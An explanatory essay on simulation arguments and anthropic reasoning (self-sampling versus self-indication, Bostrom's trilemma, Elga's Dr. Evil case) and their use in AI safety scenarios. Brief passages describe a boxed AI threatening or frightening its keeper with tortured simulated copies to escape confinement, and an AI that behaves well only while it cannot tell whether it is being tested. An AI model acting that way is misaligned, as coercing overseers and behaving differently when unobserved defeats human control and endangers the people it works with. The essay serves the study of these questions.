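# Simulation arguments and anthropic reasoning in AI safety scenarios

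## How to reason about which observer you are

Simulation arguments give reasons to take seriously the idea that one's experiences might come from a computation run by someone else. A mind whose experiences are produced this way is a simulated observer, and the world that no one is simulating is base reality. Most of these arguments depend on how many minds are simulated. If simulated minds outnumber unsimulated ones, and no mind can tell from its own experience which kind it is, then each has some reason to think it is simulated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in 2003, in which advanced civilisations simulate people like their ancestors. This is an example of anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer with certain experiences. Anthropic reasoning was first applied to the constants of nature, which might vary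 from one part of the universe to another.

People who work on AI safety have put this reasoning to some odd uses. In one story, a confined AI threatens to torture simulated copies of its human guard. In another, engineers keep an AI unsure whether it has left its test environment, hoping it will keep behaving well. In others, a future humanity promises to reward AIs that show mercy, or a prediction system concludes that its data come from simulators. The AI's or the guard's doubt about their situation restrains the AI in some of these stories and gives it leverage in others. Working out which effect to expect requires a rule for how confident to be about which observer one is, and a rule for acting on that confidence.

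### Being unsure who one is

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is. A person can know a great deal about the world and still lack this kind of belief about her own place in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he doesn't learn from either that he is Lingens or that he is in that library.

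Copying could put anyone in a similar position, even someone with a good memory. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes researchers who duplicate a man named Al and his surroundings while he sleeps. Al knows the plan in advance. The next morning, he and the duplicate wake with the same apparent memories and sensations. Both remember being Al, so Al cannot use that memory to work out which one he is. Elga concludes that Al's credence (his degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that he is the original should be 1/2.

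That answer follows from the indifference principle, under which one gives equal credence to being each of the observers whose experiences are indistinguishable from one's own. Elga defends the principle with a series of cases about coin tosses and comas, but only for observers who live in the same possible world, as Al and his duplicate do. A person reading a book and a brain in a vat that only seems to be reading one may have identical experiences, but if they belong to rival accounts of how the world is, the principle does not make those accounts equally likely. Elga calls the version without this restriction absurd.

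The condition matters for threats and promises. Someone who knows that a million copies of her exist can apply the principle directly, but if she has only heard a claim that they do, she must first decide how much to believe it.

Simulated copies fit the same pattern if a faithful simulation of a brain is conscious. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, imagine a sleeper who knows that someone will copy her brain state into a computer overnight. When she wakes up, she should put the odds that she is in the computer at 1:1 if there is one simulation and 100:1 if there are a hundred.

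It is less clear what counts as one copy. Some computers carry out every computation twice for reliability, and a simulation on such a machine could be said to contain one observer or two. Schneider and Olum find both answers awkward. If duplicates count separately, an engineer's choice of hardware changes what a simulated person should believe about herself. If identical simulations count as a single observer, the problem is worse. Suppose there are ten groups of a hundred identical simulations, and each group backs a different horse in a ten-horse race. There are then ten observers, each with a 1/10 chance of winning. After the race, the program makes a different tiny, unnoticeable change to each of the hundred winning simulations. Now there are 109 observers, 100 of them winners, and each should put her chance of having won at 100/109 although she has seen nothing new.

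Schneider and Olum count duplicates separately, but they are evidently uncomfortable doing so, because they then see no clear way to exclude a machine that only copies another machine's states, or even a magnetic tape that stores them. People who speak of "a million copies" also assume that duplicates count separately, usually without noticing.

### When the number of observers is itself in doubt

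Bostrom also starts with a case where the number of observers is known, in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. A dungeon has a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. If every prisoner bets on blue, ninety of them win.

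Suppose instead that a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one observer if the coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails, in identical rooms and with indistinguishable experiences. Every observer knows the set-up. One wakes and wonders how the coin landed. There are two competing rules for how she should answer.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she had been drawn at random from the observers in the actual world who belong to her reference class. This class is the set of observers she considers she "could have been". She starts with the coin's probability of tails, 1/2. If the class contains only the people in the rooms, every member has exactly her experiences whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she learns nothing about the coin and her probability of tails stays at 1/2. She divides that 1/2 evenly among the ten rooms, 1/20 for each.

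Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were drawn at random from all possible observers. There is one possible observer in her position if the coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails, so tails becomes more likely. The weights are 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 10 for tails, which makes her credence in tails 10/11. Her credence in being any particular one of the eleven possible people is 1/11.

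Joe Carlsmith gives the general recipe in *SIA > SSA, part 1*. Let P(W) be the probability of a world W before the observer takes her own existence into account, n the number of people in W whose evidence matches hers, and r the size of her reference class in W. Then

- SSA: new credence in W is proportional to P(W) × n/r
- SIA: new credence in W is proportional to P(W) × n

SSA's answer depends on the choice of reference class. For example, nine chimpanzees in a jungle could be added to the heads world with nothing else changed. If chimpanzees belong to the reference class, observers in rooms make up a tenth of the class on heads and all of it on tails, so SSA puts the probability of tails at 10/11. If they don't belong, it stays at 1/2. Nobody has a settled account of who belongs. Bostrom's chapter easily excludes rocks and bacteria but leaves open whether the class includes, among others,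 Neanderthals, people who have never heard of SSA, and superintelligent computers.

If the reference class includes only people with exactly one's own evidence, n/r is always 1, and people using SSA can't learn from some evidence that should change their views. Suppose ten people exist whether a fair coin lands heads or tails, but only one wears a red jacket on heads, while all ten do on tails. A person who finds herself in red should lean towards tails, but with this narrow class her credence in tails stays at 1/2.

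SIA does not need a reference class, but it favours populous worlds without limit. With a million observers instead of ten, tails becomes almost certain, on no evidence except the observer's existence. Radford Neal restates Bostrom's objection to this in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. One theory predicts about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe, and its rival predicts about ten. A "presumptuous philosopher" who accepts SIA considers the first theory a trillion times likelier and would keep believing it despite almost any contrary experiment, since the chance that an experiment was botched is always greater than one in a trillion. Bostrom rejects SIA for this reason, while Carlsmith accepts the result as less bad than the alternatives. The dispute remains open, and it matters most when it is uncertain whether the copies exist.

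### Why a credence does not settle what to do

Part of the disagreement may be about what a credence is for. *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats a credence as a number chosen to minimise the expected penalty for error, which is the square of the credence's distance from the truth. When several copies make the same error, averaging their penalties gives SSA and adding them gives SIA. In the coin example, with p as the credence in tails, averaging means minimising ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which gives p = 1/2. Adding means minimising ½ × 10(1 − p)² + ½p², which gives p = 10/11.

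The same choice comes up whenever something practical depends on the guess. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's post offers two cases in which observers have the same evidence about which person they are but should guess differently. In both, one person exists if a coin lands heads and ten exist if it lands tails. If God will kill everyone who guesses wrong, the observers should all guess tails, because wrongly guessing heads would kill ten people and wrongly guessing tails would kill one. If God will instead reward the whole universe when most of its people guess right, and the coin favours heads by 51 to 49, they should guess heads.

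What an observer should do also depends on what she thinks her choice will bring about, and theories of rational choice disagree here. Philosophers usually illustrate this disagreement with Newcomb's problem. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Beforehand, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

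A follower of causal decision theory counts only what her choice causes. The predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty, and she cannot change that. Whatever the box holds, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so she takes both. A follower of evidential decision theory compares the payoffs she should expect given each choice. If she takes one box, she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she takes both, she expects $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000, so she takes one.

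In policy evaluation, the player looks for the rule that does best when every copy and every prediction of her follows it, and then acts on that rule. Updateless decision theory recommends this method, and is called updateless because she does not revise the rule in light of what she later sees. In the standard Newcomb problem, she takes one box, as the evidential theorist does. They disagree when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the larger one only for players who would leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. Once the evidential theorist sees the million, she has nothing more to learn from her own choice, so she takes both boxes. The updateless player leaves the thousand, because players who follow that rule are the ones who find the million.

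A predictor might make a prediction by running a simulation of the player, which turns Newcomb's problem into a problem about which observer one is. Suppose the player gives credence 1/2 to being the simulation and cares how much money the player in base reality ends up with. She then has a reason to take one box even on causal decision theory, because doing so causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box if she is the simulation and costs $1,000 if she is not. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether a causal decision theorist with suitable self-locating beliefs can match the policy that looks best in advance. To do this, it considers theories that assign credences to the agent's future actions as well as to her present state.

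### Different credences, same choice

When a choice depends on both a credence and a view about what one's choice controls, two people can disagree on both and still act alike. Armstrong (2011) illustrates this with a bet in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Every observer the machine creates may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. In Armstrong's version, tails produces two observers, and the most an observer should pay is either £1/2 or £2/3. The calculation below uses ten observers on tails instead.

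| Credence in tails | Purchases the buyer takes her choice to settle | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (SSA) | only her own | £1/2 |
| 1/2 (SSA) | those of all the copies | £10/11 |
| 10/11 (SIA) | only her own | £10/11 |
| 10/11 (SIA) | those of all the copies | £100/101 |

The buyers in the middle rows both pay up to £10/11, for different reasons. One thinks tails is no more likely than heads, but reasons that if she buys, all ten copies on tails buy, and she cares about the total. The other thinks tails is ten times as likely as heads and considers only her own coupon. Someone watching them bet could not tell which credence either held. In Armstrong's terms, an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally acts like a causal decision theorist who uses SIA.

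In the last row, someone counts the copies twice, once in her credence and again in her choice. At a price of £0.95, she and all her copies buy, and together they lose about 22 pence per toss on average.

Armstrong's remedy is to leave out credences about which copy one is and ask which rule one would have wanted, before the coin fell, all the copies to follow. If the rule is to buy at price x, someone who adds up the copies' winnings expects ½ × 10(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive when x is below £10/11. Someone who averages them expects ½(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive when x is below £1/2. Whether to add or average is a question about values, and Armstrong shows that it is harder than it looks, even for selfish agents.

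In his two-copy version, an observer who cares about nobody else ignores the other copy on tails. Her highest price depends on whether she cares what happens on heads if the machine creates the other copy instead of her. If she cares only about one particular body, that outcome doesn't matter to her, and her highest price is £2/3. If she cares about whoever has her psychology when only one such person exists, it is £1/2.

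Anthropic decision theory extends the method to agents who are not exact copies. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, for instance that they will decide alike. A linking is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. An agent who follows the theory accepts such linkings with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the coin's ordinary odds. Armstrong calls this the anthropic version of updateless decision theory and presents it as a practical gain, without claiming that it is the ideal theory of choice. He leaves open how agents who differ would agree to divide what they gain by cooperating. A human and an AI, or an AI and a civilisation that might simulate it, would have to negotiate that division, which two copies of one person can skip.

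### Boxed AIs and four questions

Several of the scenarios in which AI safety writers use this reasoning involve a boxed AI, which is cut off from the world except for a narrow channel to a human keeper, such as a text screen for questions and answers. The idea arose from the worry that people might build a system more capable than themselves before they know how to check its goals. If the AI were unaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with human survival or interests, a connection to networks, money or machinery would let it act on those goals. Boxing was meant to let people study the system and use its answers while it could do little by itself. The obvious weakness is that the AI could persuade or frighten the keeper into opening the box.

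Whether the doubtful party is the keeper, the AI or someone else entirely, the cases turn on the same four questions.

- Who is uncertain? The indifference principle helps only an observer whose experiences really do match those of the copies.
- Who runs the copies? Somebody must have the means to run them and a reason to do so, and the observer needs some ground for believing it that does not come from a party with an interest in her believing it.
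- What do the copies stand to gain or lose? A threat to copies moves an observer who thinks she may be one of them, or who cares about them anyway, and it may leave others cold.
- Can the observer find out the truth? If a test exists, she may be able to wait for its result before committing herself. An AI that behaves well only because it may be in a simulation has that reason for just as long as it cannot tell.

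## Do simulated observers outnumber real ones? Bostrom's argument

The observers in the coin and dungeon examples knew how their situation had come about, but people on Earth don't know whether simulated people exist, let alone how many there are. Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, approaches the number indirectly by asking how much computing power an advanced civilisation could have, and how many such civilisations would use some of it to run ancestor simulations. These simulate people like the civilisation's own ancestors, in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious.

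### What it would take to simulate human history

Bostrom assumes that a computer could host a conscious mind. The general idea, which philosophers call substrate independence, is that experience depends on the structure of a computation and not on the material that carries it out, so silicon could support it as well as neurons. Bostrom assumes only a weak form of this idea, that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine detail, for instance synapse by synapse. He does not claim that every program that behaves like a person is conscious. Someone who rejects even the weak form can set the argument aside, because on her view simulated people would have no experiences.

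Bostrom next estimates how much computation it would take to simulate every human mind in history. One estimate of the brain's processing rate, scaled up from the retina, is about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Bostrom allows each of them 50 years of about 30 million seconds and concludes that the simulation would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. His figures multiply out to about ten times more, 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, but he leaves room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

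A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on known principles, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. Even at the highest of these totals, it could simulate all of human mental history a million times in about 15 seconds. A civilisation able to build one such machine might build many.

The surroundings need much less detail than the minds. Simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked. But computers inside the simulation might need to be simulated down to individual logic elements, because their users can check the results. If a simulated person noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit her memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

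Bostrom (2025) makes the same point in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, responding to a 2025 paper in which F. Vazza argues on astrophysical grounds that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that such critics assume a simulation would have to be complete. Even if complete simulations are possible, he argues, the same computing power could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones, so a simulated person should expect to be in one of those.

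### The fraction of people who are simulated

Suppose there are C civilisations at roughly our level, and H people live in each before it either dies out or becomes able to run ancestor simulations. A share p of the civilisations go on to run them, N each on average, and each simulation contains another H people. There are then C × H unsimulated people and p × C × N × H simulated ones. Dividing the simulated people by the total cancels C and H, which leaves

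f = pN / (pN + 1)

where f is the fraction of people with human-like experiences who are simulated.

| Share of civilisations that run simulations (p) | Simulations run by each (N) | pN | Fraction simulated (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 99.9% |

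The fraction of observers who are simulated depends only on the product pN. If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations, almost everyone is simulated. The fraction drops to nearly zero if only one in a billion does, but a large enough N can offset even that small a share. In the last row, each of those rare civilisations runs a trillion simulations, and the fraction returns to 99.9%.

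Bostrom gets p by multiplying two shares: the share of civilisations that survive to technological maturity, and the share of mature civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations and able to. Because the computing estimates allow N to be enormous, f is close to 1 unless one of those shares is tiny. So he concludes that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach technological maturity.
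2. Almost no mature civilisations run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

Bostrom says that, with so little known, it seems sensible to spread one's credence roughly evenly over the three possibilities. He does not conclude that we are simulated, although many people remember the paper that way. In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2009) repeats the point in reply to Anthony Brueckner, who he thinks misread him. In *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2011) quotes an email in which Bostrom adds that going further would mean thinking about the motives advanced civilisations might have for creating simulations.

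The second proposition requires virtually every mature civilisation either to ban ancestor simulations effectively or to contain nobody with both the wish and the means to run them. It would not be enough for most civilisations to find the simulations boring or cruel, because one wealthy enthusiast could run a huge number. Bostrom infers that such societies would be very different from ours, where many people would run an ancestor simulation if they could afford it.

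The formula also assumes that the number of people is finite. If there are infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many real ones, the ratio between them is undefined. Bostrom's FAQ suggests using a density instead. One would draw a sphere around the computer in base reality that ultimately runs our simulation, calculate the fraction of observers inside it who are simulated, and find the limit of that fraction as the sphere grows.

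### From a fraction to a credence

Someone who knows that 99.9% of people are simulated needs a further principle to conclude that she should be 99.9% confident of being simulated herself. Elga's indifference principle would be enough if all the people involved had indistinguishable experiences, but ancestor simulations would contain billions of people with different lives. Bostrom therefore uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with human-like experiences are simulated, and someone has no information suggesting that her experiences are more or less likely than others' to be simulated, her credence that she is simulated should be x.

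Bostrom compares being simulated to carrying a stretch of junk DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it, someone who has not had her DNA sequenced should be 60% confident that she carries it, even though the carriers all have different minds and lives. He also argues that in a world where almost everyone is simulated, almost everyone who bets on being simulated wins.

The same reply applies to a common objection, that we might live early in history, before anyone has run the simulations. Bostrom grants in the FAQ that we might, but he says that simulated people who seem to live early in history could say the same, and that if everyone guessed that they lived in an early, unsimulated generation, nearly everyone would be wrong.

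Given this principle, the three-way conclusion limits what a person can consistently believe. Someone who is 70% confident that one of the first two propositions is true must be at least 30% confident in the third, and she should be about that confident that she is simulated. She can be nearly certain that she is not simulated only if she is nearly certain that civilisations like hers almost never run ancestor simulations. Bostrom therefore ends the paper by saying that unless we are living in a simulation, our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor simulation.

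### Civilisations of unequal size

H cancelled in the formula on the assumption that every civilisation had the same number of people before maturity. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) point out in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that this number can differ between civilisations, and that the three-way conclusion can then fail.

For example, suppose half of all civilisations mature after only a billion people have lived, and each then runs a thousand simulations of its past. The other half never mature, and a million billion people live in each. The formula gives f = 500/501, or 99.8%. But for every two civilisations, one of each kind, there are a thousand billion simulated people and slightly more than a million billion unsimulated ones, so the true fraction is about 0.1% and all three propositions are false.

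Their first patch is to assume that civilisations that never run many simulations are not astronomically more populous than those that do. They show that a limit of a million to one is enough, provided N is large enough. In the example, raising N from a thousand to a trillion makes simulated people outnumber the rest by a million to one. They think the limit is easy to accept. If civilisations that run simulations typically have 100 billion people before they do so, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion to exceed it. Reaching that total at a steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years, by which time one would expect a species to have died out or matured.

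Their second patch uses what we know about our place in history. It ranks everyone by how close their birth was to the creation of the first 1 MHz processor. If you are number one billion, any history that gets that far contains exactly one person with your rank, whether or not it is simulated and however long it continues afterwards. Counting only people with your rank therefore removes the effect of population size, and the original formula applies again, with p now the share of such histories that lead to simulations.

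*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports serious errors in both patches, found during an attempt to write them out in formal logic. It proposes corrected versions but describes them as much less impressive, partly because the original wording relies on vague terms of size. The table above shows how much can depend on such terms, since a share of one in a billion may or may not count as "close to zero".

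### Can ordinary experience show that one is real?

In *Are You a Sim?*, published the same year as Bostrom's paper, Weatherson accepts for the sake of argument that most human-like people are simulated, but disputes the step from that proportion to a credence that one is simulated oneself. He imagines a rational woman who knows that 90% of such people are simulated. She also knows that she stubbed her toe last night while watching baseball, drinking beer and thinking about Bostrom's argument, which is true of almost no one else. Weatherson then defines a "suman" as either an unsimulated person who has had that experience or a simulated person who has not.

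Since almost nobody has had the experience, about 90% of people are sumans. The woman does not know whether she is one, so an indifference principle seems to imply that she should be about 90% confident that she is. But because she has had the experience, she is a suman if and only if she is unsimulated. If she applies the principle both to being simulated and to being a suman, she will be about 90% confident that she is simulated and about 90% confident that she is not.

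The natural response is that her sore toe is relevant to whether she is a suman but not to whether she is simulated. Weatherson replies that Bostrom has not shown that it is irrelevant to whether she is simulated. On some theories of evidence, a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from a simulated person who seems to see one, even if neither can tell the difference, and the first person's evidence rules out her being simulated. Weatherson also warns that having no reason to think her experiences favour one hypothesis does not give a person a reason to think they are neutral. He concludes that someone who knows that most human-like people are simulated may still be very confident that she is not, without being irrational.

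In *The simulation argument*, Bostrom (2005) replies to Weatherson on theories of evidence and on artificial categories like "suman". As Birch (2012) notes in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, Bostrom does agree with Weatherson that the indifference principle limits a person's credence only before she considers her other evidence. Whether she has any other relevant evidence remains in dispute.

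The theory that unsimulated people have better evidence is of limited use to someone who can't tell whether she has it. Weatherson's view permits people to feel sure they are real, but if everyone in a mostly simulated world did so, most of them would be wrong. Anyone choosing a rule for all of them to follow would want a different one. But he is right that the neutrality of our evidence is an assumption, and it could be false. In the FAQ, Bostrom suggests that very prominent people might have an extra reason to think they are simulated, because simulators might run partial simulations that include only the people who interest them. Such simulations would have to be very common to change the overall picture. For most simulated people to live in simulations of a single mind, these would have to outnumber ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one.

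### Evidence about computers from inside a simulation

Birch's own objection is that Bostrom's scepticism is selective. Bostrom trusts physics when he estimates what a planet-sized computer could do. But to use the indifference principle, he has to assume that people have no good evidence about whether they are simulated, and so no good evidence that they have physical hands. Birch finds it strange to be surer about the limits of computation than about one's own hands. If we are simulated, the computer running the simulation may obey different physical laws from the ones we observe inside it.

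Bostrom answers this kind of objection in his FAQ by considering two cases. If we are not simulated, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument holds. If we are simulated, then simulations are obviously possible and the third proposition is true. Either way, at least one of the three propositions is true.

The second half of this reply depends on the wording of the third proposition. In the FAQ, it is that we are almost certainly living in a simulation, but in the 2003 formula, it is that almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, which does not follow from our being simulated. Birch points out that the true limits of computation might be much tighter than they look from inside a simulation, so that simulators can run only a few simulations. Bostrom can then claim only that either we are simulated or one of the original three propositions is true.

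That weaker claim isn't enough to determine how confident anyone should be. Birch shows this by changing the DNA example. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, and also that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the real share could be much higher or lower, so it is no longer clear that you should be at least 60% confident of being one.

Birch argues that a simulated person cannot use the computers in her world to infer even a minimum for the power of the real computer running the simulation. The real computer must be at least as powerful as any virtual computer it runs, but simulators could convince her that powerful computers are possible without running one. They would only need to give her the experience of finding evidence for it.

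He allows an exception for exact duplicates. If a person had an exact simulated duplicate, as in Elga's examples, the two would hold the same beliefs about physics, and those beliefs would be well founded because the unsimulated one had observed the real world. Neither would know which one she was, but both could trust the computing estimates. For ordinary simulated people, who are not exact duplicates, Bostrom needs some reason to think that simulations are usually accurate about the limits of computation. An ancestor simulation run for historical research might well be accurate, since the researchers would want to reproduce the physics of their own past, but simulators with other aims might have no reason to do so.

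### Two ways of making the argument

These objections stem from a difference between two ways of making the argument. In one, we start with the ordinary account of history, add a great many simulations in the future, and ask a person to work out where she is in that account. The problem with this version is that she can usually tell where she is.

Suppose she knows that a future law will allow simulated people only if they have six fingers on each hand. She counts five and concludes that she isn't simulated. Now suppose instead that no record of her kitchen will survive, so every simulation of her period will contain kitchens slightly different from hers. By the same reasoning, she could look at her kitchen and conclude that she is real.

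That is far too easy, yet the two cases differ only in how far the simulated lives depart from hers. To become unsure of her place in the picture, she has to reject its account of kitchens but keep its account of how many simulations there are, and it is hard to say why she should keep only the second. This version undermines itself unless some of the simulated people have exactly her experiences.

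The other way is to compare whole worlds. In one, she and her kitchen are real, and her descendants simulate people with other kitchens. In another, one of those simulated people is real, and she and her kitchen are simulated. Both worlds contain everything she has seen, so nothing she has seen can favour the first. If she finds the first world believable, she needs a reason to think worlds like the second are much less likely.

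In this version, she does not have to trust and distrust her observations at the same time, but her credence depends on how likely she considers each world before looking at any evidence, and people can differ widely about that. It is also unclear which worlds to compare. If kitchens can vary between worlds, so can the number of fingers, the laws of physics and the resources computing requires.

### When nobody knows whether the simulations exist

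Nobody knows p or N, so the argument also depends on how to reason when the number of observers is uncertain. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, combines Bostrom's first two propositions into one hypothesis, that nobody ever simulates conscious people. The alternative is that a single base civilisation gives rise to N simulated worlds, including any run by simulated civilisations. He gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2.

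If nobody runs simulations, we are certainly in base reality. If somebody does, the chance that we are is 1/(N + 1). The overall probability is therefore

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(N + 1)

which is always more than 1/2. However many simulations there might be, the probability that we are simulated never quite reaches 50%.

As Kipping intends, this corrects popular claims that we are almost certainly simulated. It is less of a challenge to Bostrom, who never claimed that anyone will run the simulations. The limit of 50% comes entirely from the starting probability of 1/2. Giving each of Bostrom's three propositions a probability of 1/3 would set the limit at 1/3, and Kipping suggests that the simulation hypothesis might deserve a starting probability below 1/2 because it is more complicated.

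His calculation also assumes that the fact that we exist is equally likely on both hypotheses. That is how someone reasons under SSA if her reference class contains everyone in the example. Under SIA, she gives extra weight to the hypothesis with more people like her. Let q be her credence, before she takes her own existence into account, that the simulations will exist, and let every world hold the same number of people. Unsimulated people exist on both hypotheses, which gives them a total weight of 1, and simulated people have a weight of q × N. So her credence that she is simulated is

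- under SSA: qN / (N + 1)
- under SIA: qN / (qN + 1)

With a million simulations, the two rules give very different answers.

| Prior credence that simulations will exist (q) | Credence in being simulated under SSA | Credence in being simulated under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | just under 50% | 99.9998% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% |

The SIA formula is Bostrom's formula with a credence in place of p. Someone who accepts SIA treats a one-in-a-thousand chance that her civilisation will run simulations much as Bostrom treats a known share of one in a thousand civilisations that do. Under SSA, doubt about whether the simulations will exist limits how confident she can be that she is simulated. The two rules agree when p and N are known. If they are unknown, anyone who finds the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning absurd will also object to SIA here,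 because it makes her nearly certain that she is simulated even though the simulations are only a possibility.

Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, without relying on the claim that most people are simulated. He starts by supposing that we are not simulated, so that our evidence about physics and computers is sound, which avoids Birch's objection. He then considers the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, counting only those who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. Even if our descendants will probably never simulate this century, there may be a small chance that they will do so a huge number of times. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million simulated people for each unsimulated person gives an expected ratio of 1,000.

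Thomas proves that the odds of being simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio, provided two conditions hold. First, within any one world, a person who knows only that she belongs to the group he counts must match her odds to the actual ratio. Second, the rest of what she knows must be mostly irrelevant, as details such as her name and address seem to be. Other considerations, such as whether her life is too dull for anyone to simulate, might be relevant, but Thomas follows Bostrom in calling them weak and speculative. He adds that a dull life may be part of a whole-world simulation run for the sake of more interesting people.

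Kipping and Thomas reach different conclusions because they disagree about what a person should believe if she supposes that she is real. On Kipping's assumptions, she starts with a credence of 1/2 that a million simulations exist. If they do, only about one person in a million is real, so supposing that she is real lowers her credence in the simulations to about one in a million. The expected ratio is then about 1 and her odds of being simulated are about even, so Kipping's result is consistent with Thomas's theorem.

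Thomas expects her to estimate the chance of future simulations from ordinary evidence about technology and human interests, and not to lower it sharply just because she supposes she is real. SIA gives the same answer, because supposing she is real does not change q under SIA. Someone who prefers SSA can accept the theorem and reject the premise, but she has to say that learning she was real would be overwhelming evidence that her descendants will never run simulations. Bostrom's closing remark about our descendants implies almost the same thing.

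These disagreements affect what we should conclude if we start running such simulations ourselves. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that this would be strong evidence against the first two propositions, so we would have to conclude that we are simulated. Kipping also finds that our being simulated would then be very probable. Thomas rejects the inference, arguing that finding many simulations in our world would directly support a high overall ratio only if our world were base reality, which the argument is supposed to make us doubt. Bostrom adds in his FAQ that simulators might save computing power by stopping simulated civilisations from running their own simulations, in which case most simulated civilisations would never run any. A civilisation that did run them would then have some evidence that it was not simulated.

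### What people have said the probability is

Published credences that we live in a simulation vary about as much as these arguments would suggest. Thomas reads Bostrom's 2003 paper as splitting credence evenly over its three propositions, which gives about one in three. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes a figure of about 20% to a 2005 paper by Bostrom. The philosopher David Chalmers put the probability above 25% in his 2022 book *Reality+*.

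| Person | Year | Credence that we are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2003 | about 1/3, if he splits it evenly |
| Bostrom | 2005 | about 20% |
| Kipping | 2020 | below 50% |
| Chalmers | 2022 | above 25% |
| Thomas | 2024 | much more likely than not |
| Bostrom | 2025 | "substantial", with no number |

In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom declines to give a number, partly because it would suggest more precision than he has. He says that people often accept his argument and then call it obvious which of the three propositions is true, but they choose different ones, and he thinks many of them are overconfident. He says the first proposition would become more likely, and the other two less likely, if we discovered a danger that destroys almost every civilisation before it matures. The second and third would become more likely if we came close to maturity ourselves with no such danger in sight.

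## Dr. Evil and the threatened duplicate

Elga's 2004 paper on the indifference principle considers someone who knows that he has a copy, whereas nobody knows whether ancestor simulations exist. Dr. Evil, safe in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, is about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. It says that the Force has made a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both men are reading the message, in which the Force apologises for not addressing its reader by name. If Dup performs the actions of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

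The Force cannot reach Dr. Evil, and he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate, so the threat can influence him only if he thinks he might be Dup. Copying protects people in this story because the wrongdoer is the one who doubts whether he is the original. But a boxed AI could send its keeper much the same message to get out.

Elga concludes that the reader of the message should give credence 1/2 to being Dup and that he should surrender, though the second conclusion needs more support than the first.

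### Knowing about a duplicate and imagining one

Dr. Evil's memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind would normally be good evidence that he is Dr. Evil, but Dup has the same memories. Elga compares his situation to that of O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking. That gives him no reason to think it is 1:00, since he would remember none at 2:00 either.

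The reader of the message can still trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life and only has to doubt that the life was his own. Elga compares him to someone who has received another person's childhood memories, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. She should be confident that somebody else held the bear.

Elga uses the case to separate two kinds of sceptical hypothesis. If an ordinary one were true, such as the hypothesis that nothing exists except a single deluded brain in a vat, most of a person's beliefs about the world would be false. She can reasonably give it very little credence even if she cannot rule it out. A self-locating hypothesis is consistent with her beliefs about what the world contains and changes only her place in it. Elga sees no reason to start with a bias against self-locating hypotheses.

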